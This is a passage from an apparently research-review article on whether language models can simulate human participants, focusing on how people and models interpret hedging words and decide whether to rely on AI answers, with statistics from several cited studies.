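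Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues assembled an archive of 70 survey experiments with representative US samples, and GPT-4 also did well on these. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones across 156 comparisons (Cui and colleagues' total of 156 experiments is a coincidence). The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't explain it. This is probably the best general evidence for simulation.

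But predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be far off in size. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions on the same archive with a baseline that always predicts no effect. GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than the baseline's. Rescaling each study's predictions by a factor learned from the other studies made it 66% lower. GPT-4 predicted well which effects were larger, but human results were needed to correct the scale of its predictions.

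Shao and colleagues also show how easily a simulation can pass a test of size. Researchers commonly set a margin, δ, and declare a match if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies within it. A simulation that always predicts zero passes this test whenever

|*b*| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where *b* is the effect measured in people and SE is its standard error. So if a greeting raises reliance by 1.7 points with a standard error of 1 point, and the margin is 5 points, a simulated reader that ignores greetings passes, because 1.7 + 1.645 is about 3.3.

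This happened often in the archive. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always predicting zero would have passed 42 of those 58. A simulation that didn't respond to the treatments but had as much random noise as GPT-4 would have passed about 61 of the 156. The number of passes is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments. The evidence that it did is the 16 comparisons that GPT-4 passed and the zero prediction failed, since chance alone would have produced fewer than two. Researchers should therefore test simulated readers where people respond strongly. The gap of 75 points or more between strong and weak markers in *REL-A.I.* is a much better test than the greetings.

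Simulated effects can also be too small. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in an experiment that told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. This information shifted real participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The simulation passed three of the four tests on what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have passed those three too. The researchers chose to emphasise the result on beliefs after seeing the data, so it deserves a little caution.

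Giving a model more information about the people it simulates reduces its overestimation of effects but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and had them complete surveys, economic games and five published experiments. In the latest version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5 answered in each person's place. It overestimated the experimental effects by a median factor of 8.2 when given only demographic details, and by 4.9 when given the interview and survey answers. The simulated and human effects still had a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments, so a high correlation again did not mean that the effect sizes were accurate.

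Researchers often use simulations to plan how many people a real study needs. If a simulation inflated the effect by a factor of 4.9, the plan would call for only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed, because the required number is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size.

One of the five experiments had almost no effect on people (0.04 standard deviations). The simulations based on demographics produced a significant effect of 0.23, and those based on survey answers produced a significant one in the opposite direction. The simulations that included interviews correctly produced no significant effect, which is encouraging, though this is only one experiment.

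*Bias Cascade* (2026), which tests simulations on 30 classic social experiments, distinguishes matching people's individual responses from matching the experimental effect. A simulated reader has to match the effect to support any claim about wording. It could rely on confident answers exactly as much as people do and still respond differently from them when an answer is hedged.

### Individuals and groups

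Park and colleagues' results on individuals look impressive until one compares them with simple guesses. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the accuracies were:

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interviews | 69.4% |
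| Simulation from interviews and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the work reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also cites this figure. Such scores divide the simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency. On the table's figures, the interview simulations would score 87%, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75%. The interviews still added information, whereas a demographic prompt added almost none, and a persona prompt in an evaluation of AI answers usually contains little more than demographics.

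The economic games may be a better guide to reliance, since they involve choices with something at stake. The interviews didn't make the simulations more accurate in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. Park and colleagues attribute the problem to simulations staying too close to the choice that earns the most money. A simulated reader with that tendency might check answers whenever checking is worth the effort, which real readers often don't do.

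In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on the General Social Survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. They gave the models only demographic details. No model predicted an individual's answer better than a lookup table of what people with the same demographics usually say. The best model tied with the table on the American questions, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table on the international ones.

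The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers, especially when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single reply. This fits the example of the 100 people above, where picking the most likely answer for each person distorts the total. An evaluator who needs only the share of people who would use an answer should probably ask the models for that share directly.

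The simulated answers often exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest Claude model in the test, the typical gap between groups was more than twice the real one. The model also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of international ones. For some models, up to 41% of the international comparisons showed a large split where people barely differed. The larger models were no better in this respect.

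Park and colleagues found that answers simulated from demographics varied only 70% as much as real people's answers. Together, the two studies suggest that simulated people differ too little within a group and too much between groups. A claim such as "older users overrely on this system more" depends on both kinds of variation being right, so it is among the least safe claims to base on persona prompts. Both surveys measure opinions. Group differences in reliance on AI could be easier to simulate, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

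The order of the answer options can also change a simulated reader's response. When Chen and colleagues reversed the options on the American survey, about 10% of the Claude models' predictions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they reran the same prompt. Some of those changes will cancel out in an average, but an evaluator looking for a difference of two or three points in reliance should at least swap the order of "use the answer" and "look it up" and check whether the difference remains.

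### From a tested setting to a new one

Evaluators want simulated readers for wordings and systems that nobody has tested on people. Researchers usually compare a model with people in one setting, find a good match, and then use the model alone in related settings, a procedure Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". A good match may mean that the model shows the same significant effects as people, that its effects correlate highly with theirs, that it predicts individuals accurately, or that judges can't tell its answers from human ones. Hullman and colleagues call all of these criteria heuristic because none guarantees that the model will also match people in the new settings.

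Trust games are one example. In the standard game, one player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player may send some of it back. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, because the sender takes a risk in the hope of a return. In the dictator game, the second player can't send anything back, so comparing the two games isolates the effect of expecting a return.

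In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play these games as invented personas. In the earlier human studies they used for comparison, people sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 and $6.30. Both sent more when a return was possible, but the difference was $2.40 for people and $0.60 for GPT-4.

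In another comparison, the effect simulated by GPT-4 was too large. Players chose between a fixed sum and a risk with a 46% chance of success. Among people, 54% took the risk when success depended on another person's choice and 29% when it depended on a gamble, a gap of 25 points. For GPT-4, the figures were 72% and 21%, a gap of 51 points. These games are closely related, but the simulated effect was twice the human one in this comparison and a quarter of it in the other, so no single correction factor would fix both.

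Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 closely matches human trust behaviour and that simulating such behaviour is feasible. Their results support a match in direction, at least for GPT-4 (smaller models often failed), but not in size. They offer almost no support for simulating trust in an AI's answers, because a sender in a trust game judges whether the other player will be generous, whereas a reader judges whether a statement is true. Someone can rightly believe what an AI says about the capital of Malawi while thinking it has no goodwill. The game contains no statement, hedge or right answer, so it can't show whether a simulated reader responds to wording or whether the model's own knowledge interferes. The hidden-answer game that Wang and Hu reran with simulated users is a far closer test of trust in answers.

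Hullman and colleagues give two conditions, drawn from work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, for safely replacing people with a model in new settings. One is that the model's training data contain none of the relevant experiments. Otherwise, the model may match people's responses because it has memorised the experiments, and then fail on anything new. This condition is hard to check for commercial models, because their developers rarely publish the training data. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the published experiments in all 20 attempts, although it couldn't recall the key figure when asked.

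The other condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Small errors are not enough. If a simulated reader is slightly too sceptical of confident answers and slightly too accepting of hedged ones, its average error can be zero while its estimate of what a hedge does is too low. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Showing that errors don't line up with the wording in this way requires human data on the very wordings in question, and an evaluator who had enough of those wouldn't need the simulation. (Statistical correction, which combines a small human sample with many simulated answers, is a way around this.)

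An evaluator could also justify the step more modestly by listing every combination of marker, subject and answer type that matters, picking some at random, and testing those on people. The simulated reader's performance on this sample is then a fair estimate of its performance on the whole list, even if its model has memorised some of the items. The estimate covers only that list, so a new style of answer, or a new system whose wording falls outside it, would need a new test.

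"Simulate-then-validate", in which researchers simulate many possible experiments and run only the most promising ones on people, requires less accuracy from the model. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this use after finding that simulated participants matched the direction of human responses in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size. An evaluator with fifty possible disclaimers and money to test three could reasonably work this way, because no claim about people would rest on the simulation.

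The results would still depend on the simulation ranking the disclaimers in roughly the right order. Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulated ranking is less precise than it looks, particularly when the real effects are small. In one set of simulated social interactions they describe, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones. The human test will reveal any disclaimer that worked only in simulation. But a disclaimer that the simulated reader ignored would never reach that test, even if people would have heeded it. Adding a few randomly chosen rejected disclaimers to the human study would give some idea of how often this happens.

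## Reading a probability from a hedge

The narrowest question to ask a simulated reader about a hedge is what probability a word like "probably" or "possible" conveys. The reader doesn't have to believe the hedged answer or use it. Models come closer to people on this task than on most others. But they match the average person much better than the differences between people, and they do worse when they already have information about whether the hedged statement is true.

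### What people take the words to mean

Psychologists have been asking people to put numbers on hedges like "possible" for more than fifty years. People agree fairly well on the order of the words but much less on the numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses an older benchmark, Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, which puts the average at about 37%. The answers cluster near 0% and near 50%, so neither average describes a typical reader. Some people apparently take "possible" to mean that something can't be ruled out, and others that it could go either way.

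The same hedge also means different things in different contexts. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people read a hedge as a higher probability when the event is common, so a "likely" shower should sound more probable in a rainy city than in a desert. People also read a hedge as a higher probability when the event is more severe. They take "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. They seem to assume the speaker is being tactful, since speakers often soften bad news.

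So a hedge has no single correct value, and a simulated reader that always gave "possible" the same probability would misrepresent people. *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023) found that GPT-4's estimates for "low risk" and "not certain" differed between two contexts. For example, it estimated that "low risk" investments had an 85% chance of gaining value. To represent people accurately, a simulated reader's estimates must change with context in the same direction and by the same amount as people's do.

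### A close match with the average reader

In 2024, Belem and colleagues compared how 94 people in the United States and ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, read hedges as probabilities. Each question gave a sentence such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is, in steps of five from 0 to 100. The researchers combined 14 hedges and similar expressions with 60 statements that nobody could check, so readers had to rely on the wording. Each person answered 28 questions, which gave 188 human answers per expression. The models got similar instructions and two worked examples, and the researchers used each model's most probable answer.

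The main score is the percentage of human answers that match the model's answer. If 30% of people put "likely" at 70, a model that answers 70 scores 30. The table also shows how far the average reading was from the human average, and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers.

| | Agreement score | Error in average reading (points) | Interquartile range (points) |
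|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.6 | 8.9 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 23.6 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 17.8 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| OLMo (7B) | 11.1 | 21.4 | 36.5 |

(For people, the first two columns describe the average individual and the last describes the whole group.)

Seven of the ten models agreed with the human population better than the average person did. This sounds as if the models were more human than people, but it follows from the way the score works. Suppose 40% of people answer 70, 30% answer 65 and 30% answer 75. A model that always answers 70 scores 40. A person picked at random scores, on average,

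0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

or 34. Any model that finds the most popular answer and never departs from it will beat individual people, and it will do so precisely because it doesn't vary as they do.

GPT-4's answers varied less than a tenth as much as people's. Llama 3 (8B) had almost exactly the human spread, but its average readings were off by 12 points, so its variation didn't reflect the differences among people. Sampling answers in proportion to the models' probabilities didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4's interquartile range stayed at 1.2, while GPT-4o's jumped to 39, although part of that jump probably comes from how the researchers counted replies that weren't numbers. An evaluator therefore can't run one model many times to find out how differently people will read a hedge.

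### When the model knows the answer

Belem and colleagues then replaced the pets with easy trivia, half of it true and half false, and recruited a new group of 89 people. Two of the sentences readers could see were, in effect:

- Maria believes it is possible that New York is known as the Big Apple.
- Maria believes it is possible that New York is known as the Big Orange.

Both questions ask what Maria thinks, and both sentences use the same hedge, so a reader should give about the same number each time, but the models often didn't. Across the six best models, readings were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. The difference was about 6 points for "uncertain" but 49.5 for "possible". As an invented example of the larger gap, a model might put Maria's confidence at 65% for the Big Apple and 15% for the Big Orange.

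As with ChatGPT's headlines about climate change and vaccines, the model's own knowledge has affected its reading of the hedge. People showed the same tendency much more weakly: their agreement score fell by 0.9 points when the statements became checkable, compared with an average of 4.3 for the models. The size of the effect also varies with the set-up. On another 400 statements, from school science, it ranged from 6 to 17 points for every model except the smallest. When the researchers used the models' full range of likely answers instead of the top one, the gap on the trivia was 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 and 28 for ChatGPT.

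An evaluator who looks only at averages could miss the leak, because readings that are too high for true statements and too low for false ones can cancel out. On the trivia, GPT-4's average readings moved closer to the human ones, with the error falling from 4.6 points to 3.8, even though its agreement score got worse.

In a simulation of people, the leak is an error, because people do this very little when the question is plainly about Maria's view. The reasoning behind it may still be sensible. A reader who knows New York's nickname might think that Maria probably knows it too and is only being cautious, much as people take a hedge to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

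This error also damages measurements of well-placed trust. If an AI system opens every answer with "It's possible that", whether the answer is right or wrong, its wording doesn't help readers spot mistakes. A simulated reader with a 49.5-point leak would still rate the right answers as sounding far more confident than the wrong ones, and the evaluator would conclude that the system hedges in the right places. One precaution is to measure how the simulated reader interprets each hedge in statements it can't check, then use that value for every answer containing the hedge. This removes the leak, but it also removes the effects that context has on people.

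### Why other studies seem to disagree

Several studies appear to contradict the finding that models read hedges roughly as people do. Most of them measured something else.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models' readings of 17 expressions with those of 123 people they surveyed. GPT-3.5's readings differed significantly from people's on 11 expressions and GPT-4's on 12. Some differences were large. For example, GPT-4's median reading of "likely" was 15 points away from people's. There was no significant difference for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even". The study's significance test also detects differences that the 2024 agreement score ignores or even rewards. A model whose answers are all bunched at one value can differ significantly from a varied human group while staying close to its average.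 Both studies found that GPT-4 varied less than people.

Newer models still put the expressions in the right order. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. The models matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers than people do, and the largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Human answers for "possible" cluster near zero and near fifty, so the models appear to match mostly the higher group. Petridis and colleagues note that models also disagreed with each other most about "possible", as people do, but this doesn't show that any one model would reproduce the two groups.

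Pairs of opposites give a rough estimate of the upward shift. If μ is the average reading of a word, then for "unlikely" and "likely"

*D* = μ(unlikely) + μ(likely) − 100

is zero when the two words divide the scale neatly. It is −15 for people and about −4 for the models. The difference of 11 points is the models' combined shift on the two words, so they read each word about 5 points higher than people on average. For "improbable" and "probable", the same calculation gives a shift of between 3 and 4 points per word. These are modest errors compared with the disagreement between people. There is some sign that the shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is weak (an average difference of 2.1 points, *p* = .05).

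When Petridis and colleagues asked models for a short explanation along with the number, each model became more consistent with itself, but the models differed more from each other. An evaluator who asks for reasons may therefore get steadier results that depend more on which model they chose. The prompts contained only the hedging word, with no speaker or statement, so the study can't show whether newer models leak less.

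The sharpest apparent contradiction comes from Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* They compiled human readings of 115 phrases from earlier studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase, and compared them with values for GPT-4o:

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

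Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions using phrases such as "likely", then chose the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. The 36% for "very likely" is therefore more like a record of how often GPT-4o was right when it used the phrase, and the 0% for "likely" doesn't show that GPT-4o understood the word to mean 0%. Some of the values probably also rest on very few answers. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" have the same value to three decimal places, which would be unlikely with plentiful data.

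"Very likely" can correspond to three different numbers: the probability people take it to mean, the probability a model assigns to it when someone else writes it, and how often a model is right when it writes the phrase itself. A simulated reader needs to use the first. The third belongs in the answer key, and the phrase misleads people when the first and third differ.

That gap can be severe. On a set of school mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues used the human values to score the confidence in GPT-4o's answers. The right answer scored higher than the wrong one in only 41% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A simulated reader should be misled by GPT-4o's hedges on these problems, as people would be, and if it did better, that would be a sign of leakage.

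In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied the reverse task of choosing a hedge to describe probabilities. They gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities, for example of a flood or of cancer, and had them choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but their choices for different inputs often clashed. For instance, they used "likely" for a lower probability than one they had called "unlikely". Supplying the summary figures in advance made the choices less sensitive to the subject but didn't fix them.

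This is a problem for anyone who wants models to explain risks to patients. The result is weaker evidence about simulated readers, because Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored each model against its own ordering and involved no human readers. Choosing a phrase and interpreting one are also different skills, although the strongest models can do both in simple cases. Petridis and colleagues had models turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. The leading models generally returned a number close to the original, while a few others did no better than chance.

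### Hedges in other languages

Results from English prompts may not hold in other languages. Tang and colleagues found that switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved GPT-3.5's median reading of "we doubt" by 65 points and GPT-4's by 40. One likely reason is that the common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that the claim is probably true.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* collected people's interpretations of an AI's expressed certainty in seven languages. About ten native speakers per language saw 80 answers written by GPT-5 mini at four levels of certainty, and gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI might have in each. A range suits this task because people rarely have an exact number in mind. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least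 certain phrases higher values than other speakers did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values.

Some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini's "high certainty" phrases may not be equally strong in every language. The study also excluded people who gave very low values to high-certainty phrases or very high values to low-certainty ones. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and two of the ten Chinese speakers, but nobody in the four European languages. The filter was meant to catch careless participants, but it may have also removed some who read hedges differently, so the true spread could be wider.

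The researchers then tried to predict the human readings automatically. A version of Llama 3.1 (8B) trained on some of the readings was off by an average of 18 points on the rest. A much simpler method, which averaged people's ratings of the most similar phrases, was off by 7.5. The 560 rated answers were too few to test how well a larger model could do. Still, an evaluator who has human ratings of common hedges should probably look hedges up before asking a model to interpret them.

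### Scoring how assertive a text sounds

Most AI answers contain no clear probability word, so evaluators also use models to score how confident a whole passage sounds. An early example, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), trained GPT-4o on 800 texts that human coders had rated for assertiveness, then tested it on explanations of whether political claims were true. GPT-4o rewrote each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version, and 467 people each rated four explanations.

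The overall correlation with human ratings was 0.55 (0.59 in one of the paper's tables), but much of it comes from differences between the three versions of the explanations. Within each version, the correlation was 0.40 for the originals, 0.37 for the more assertive explanations and only 0.05 for the less assertive ones. Correlations usually shrink within a narrower group, but that doesn't explain why the third was so much lower than the other two. The scores distinguished texts that had been made to sound unsure from the other versions, but they barely predicted which of two unsure texts would sound less sure to people. An evaluator comparing hedges often needs to know this.

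Comparing two texts directly seems to work better. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change how certain a text sounds when they reword it. In one example, a radiology report gives lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase presents it as the explanation. GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two versions expressed the main finding with more certainty, using a five-point scale. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the first or second text.

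To check the judge, 129 people rated pairs from a set of 240. They agreed with each other weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's rank correlation with the average human judgement was 0.47, while the average individual's correlation with everyone else was 0.34. The model is therefore a better guide to the group's view than a randomly chosen person, though part of its advantage may again come from variation between individuals. With a correlation of 0.47, the model can also easily be wrong about any single pair.

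Comparing the two versions directly should also reduce the leak. Both make the same claim, so if the model's belief about that claim shifts its reading of both by the same amount, the difference between the two readings stays correct. The shifts won't cancel completely, because the leak is much larger for some words than for others. Replacing "possible" with "uncertain", for example, changes the size of the leak as well as the hedge.

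With this judge, *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that rewording changed the certainty of up to 75% of texts, and that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. The tendency to raise certainty is a fairly reliable finding, since random errors by the judge wouldn't favour one direction. The 75% figure is less reliable because it counts every difference the judge detected, including slight ones many readers wouldn't notice.

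### From a reading to a decision

A model that agrees with people on the scale has learned the conventional strength of the words. This is enough to check whether a system's hedges come in a sensible order, or to estimate how confident a plainly worded hedge will sound to English speakers on average. The agreement doesn't show that the model would act on the hedge as people do.

One reason is that a decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Let *G* be the value of using a right answer, *L* the cost of using a wrong one and *v* the value of looking the answer up instead. A reader who thinks the answer has probability *p* of being right gains by using it when

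*p* > (*L* + *v*) / (*G* + *L*)

With the trivia game's scoring, this gives the same 50% threshold as before. If looking up the answer loses a quarter of a point, the threshold drops to 37.5%. If instead a wrong answer loses nine points, as it might for a question about a medicine, the threshold rises to 90%. Two readers may both take "likely" to mean 66%, yet one may accept the answer while the other looks it up, because they see the stakes differently or because one is less willing to check.

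The missing spread can distort simulated effects even when the threshold is known. Suppose people read a hedge as 55% on average, their readings follow a bell curve with an interquartile range of 15 points, and everyone uses answers that seem more than 50% likely to be right. About 67% of people would then use the answer. A simulated reader with the same average and GPT-4's interquartile range of 1.2 points would use it practically every time. If the threshold rises to 60%, the human figure falls to about 33% and the simulated one to almost nothing. The simulated drop is about three times as large as the human one, even though the average readings match. This may be one reason why simulated effects are so often larger than human ones.

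Data from Japanese readers suggest that people can perceive less confidence in an answer and still rely on it more. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* found that Japanese readers perceived less confidence in strongly worded answers than speakers of any other language did. In the multilingual trivia game, Japanese speakers relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, at every strength of wording. The two studies used different people and different phrases, so the contrast isn't a clean test. But an evaluator who had only the confidence ratings, even perfectly simulated ones, would have predicted that Japanese readers would be the most cautious about strongly worded answers.

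## Deciding whether to use an answer

Instead of asking a simulated reader for a probability, an evaluator can ask it directly whether it would use an answer. Wang and Hu tested this in October 2026 by rerunning the subject experiment from *REL-A.I.* with language models in place of the players. Like the original players, the models could not see the answers. The best model ranked the markers much as people did but relied on confidently worded answers only half as often.

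### Two ways to collect a decision

Zhou and colleagues published 15 human rates, one for each of three marker strengths in five subjects, and the 90 questions behind them. They didn't publish the players' individual choices or say which marker went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to make the pairings themselves. In their first protocol, Wang and Hu assigned markers to questions at random but kept the original numbers of four strong, ten moderate and four weak per subject. Four open models, none much larger than 7 billion parameters, then replied "RELY" or "LOOK_UP". Wang and Hu ran this protocol 48 times with each model and started a new conversation for every decision.

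These small models mostly made the same choice regardless of the answer. Qwen 0.5B, the smallest, looked up every answer. Phi-3.5-mini relied on nearly every answer, including 83% of weakly worded mathematics answers, while people relied on 15% of those. The four models' reliance rates differed from people's by 38 to 50 percentage points on average. Guessing 50% for every type of answer would have been off by only 27 points.

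The second protocol labelled the two choices A and B. Wang and Hu recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter instead of collecting replies. To balance option order, they presented every question once with A meaning "rely" and once with B meaning "rely", then averaged the two. They also used all three strengths of marker ("I'm certain it's", "I think it's" and "I'm not sure it's") with each question, for a total of 90 × 3 × 2 = 540 prompts per model. This protocol included larger models, up to the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Mistral Small.

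The table gives some of the resulting reliance rates, in per cent:

| Subject and marker | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strong | 90.1 | 43.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 |
| Mathematics, moderate | 58.5 | 35.0 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Mathematics, weak | 14.6 | 13.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Philosophy, strong | 89.1 | 52.6 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| Philosophy, weak | 6.2 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
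| Law, strong | 83.3 | 33.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Law, weak | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Mistral Small came closest to people, with an average error of 22.5 points across all 15 rates. The Qwen models had average errors of 30.9 points (72B), 35.5 (32B) and 43.5 (7B), all worse than guessing 50% for every rate.

Qwen 7B gave contradictory results under the two protocols. In the first, it relied on 30% of strongly worded answers about world religion and 5% of those about mathematics. In the second, the figures were 0.4% and 37%. An evaluator using the model to decide which subject most needs a warning would have got opposite answers. The protocols differed in their labels, marker phrases and pairings, and in whether the researchers sampled replies or read off probabilities, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

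*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found a similar reversal. All eight models tested, which were from 2023 and 2024, rated their trust in human experts higher on average than their trust in algorithms. But when the models saw ten past predictions each from an expert and an algorithm and had to bet on one of them, they bet on the algorithm more often, even though each was more accurate in half the trials.

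### The right order and the wrong amounts

Mistral Small's rates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, and the two larger Qwen models scored 0.87 and 0.88. A rank correlation uses only the order of the 15 rates, so it can be this high even with errors of 22 to 36 points. The human rates fall into three separate bands: 83% to 90% for strong markers, 50% to 60% for moderate ones and 6% to 15% for weak ones. A rule that gave every subject the same rate within each band would score 0.94. A correlation above 0.8 therefore shows little more than that the model usually put "I'm certain" above "I think", and "I think" above "I'm not sure".

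Averaging over the five subjects shows where Mistral Small went wrong:

| Marker | People | Mistral Small | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 86.7% | 42.9% | −43.7 |
| Moderate | 54.3% | 33.2% | −21.1 |
| Weak | 9.4% | 11.1% | +1.7 |

Replacing a weak marker with a strong one raised reliance by 77 points among people but by 32 points in the simulation with Mistral Small, so the simulation underestimated the effect of wording by about 45 points. No single multiplier would correct this. Doubling the simulated rates would roughly match the human rate for strong markers, but would raise the rate for weak markers to more than twice the human rate.

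Nearly all the error is on answers with strong or moderate markers. On weakly worded answers, Mistral Small was off by an average of 2.5 points, so an evaluator who checked only those would have found an excellent match. The simulation still has some use for predicting the effect of wording, since a prediction that wording has no effect would have been off by 77 points.

Nobody has tested why Mistral Small relied so little on confident answers. Players met strong, moderate and weak markers from the same agent over many rounds, while each prompt to a model contained only one marker, so the contrast may have made "I'm certain" sound stronger to the players. Another possible explanation is that the model's low reliance was reasonable, since nearly half of the confidently worded answers from the 2023 models behind these markers were wrong. A reader who knew this might well look most answers up,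 but a model that behaves this way is a poor simulation of people who look up fewer.

### What happens to 100 wrong answers

Players couldn't see the answers, so their reliance rates apply equally to right and wrong ones. Suppose an AI system gives 100 wrong answers to mathematics questions, all opening with strong markers. People would use about 90 of them, but Mistral Small predicts 43, so the simulation misses more than half of the wrong answers people would use.

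The simulation also underestimates the benefit of hedging. If the system opened the same 100 answers with weak markers, people would use about 15 of them, so hedging would prevent roughly 75 uses. Calculated from Mistral Small's rates, the benefit is only about 30 uses prevented. A developer who worried that hedging would drive users to a more confident-sounding competitor could decide against hedging because of an underestimate this large.

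For 100 right answers with strong markers, Mistral Small errs in the opposite direction, predicting that people would look up 57 of them when they would look up 10. An evaluator who believed the simulation would conclude that people are far too reluctant to use confident answers, and might advise the developer to make the system sound even more confident.

The larger Qwen model, Qwen 72B, could do even more harm. In law, people would use 83 of 100 wrong answers that sounded confident, but the model predicts they would use fewer than two. Someone relying on its predictions would conclude that overreliance on legal answers hardly exists.

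### Worse than ignoring the subject

Subject had a much smaller effect on people than wording did, and the models handled it much less well. Wang and Hu compared every pair of subjects within each strength of marker, which gives 30 differences, and measured how far each simulated difference was from the human one. Average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Source of the prediction | Error in subject effects |
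|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 8.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 9.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 19.6 |
| Assuming that subject has no effect | 4.6 |
| Estimated repeat of the human study | 3.5 |

An evaluator would have done better to assume that subject makes no difference than to ask any of these models. The reason is a condition that Shao and colleagues derive for comparing simulated effects with a prediction of zero. If *h* is the human effect and *s* the simulated one, the simulation is closer than zero only when

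|*s* − *h*| < |*h*|

which means that *s* must have the same sign as *h* and be less than twice as large. Mistral Small's wording effect satisfies this, but many of its subject effects don't. For moderate markers, people relied on algebra answers 7.1 points more than on philosophy answers, while Mistral Small relied on them 17.3 points less. Qwen 72B was often right about the direction and wrong about the scale. For strong markers, people relied on mathematics 6.8 points more than on law, and the model's difference was 53.4 points.

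A model can also score well on this measure without changing its behavior at all. In the first protocol, Qwen 0.5B had the lowest error in subject effects, 4.6 points, because it looked up every answer in every subject.

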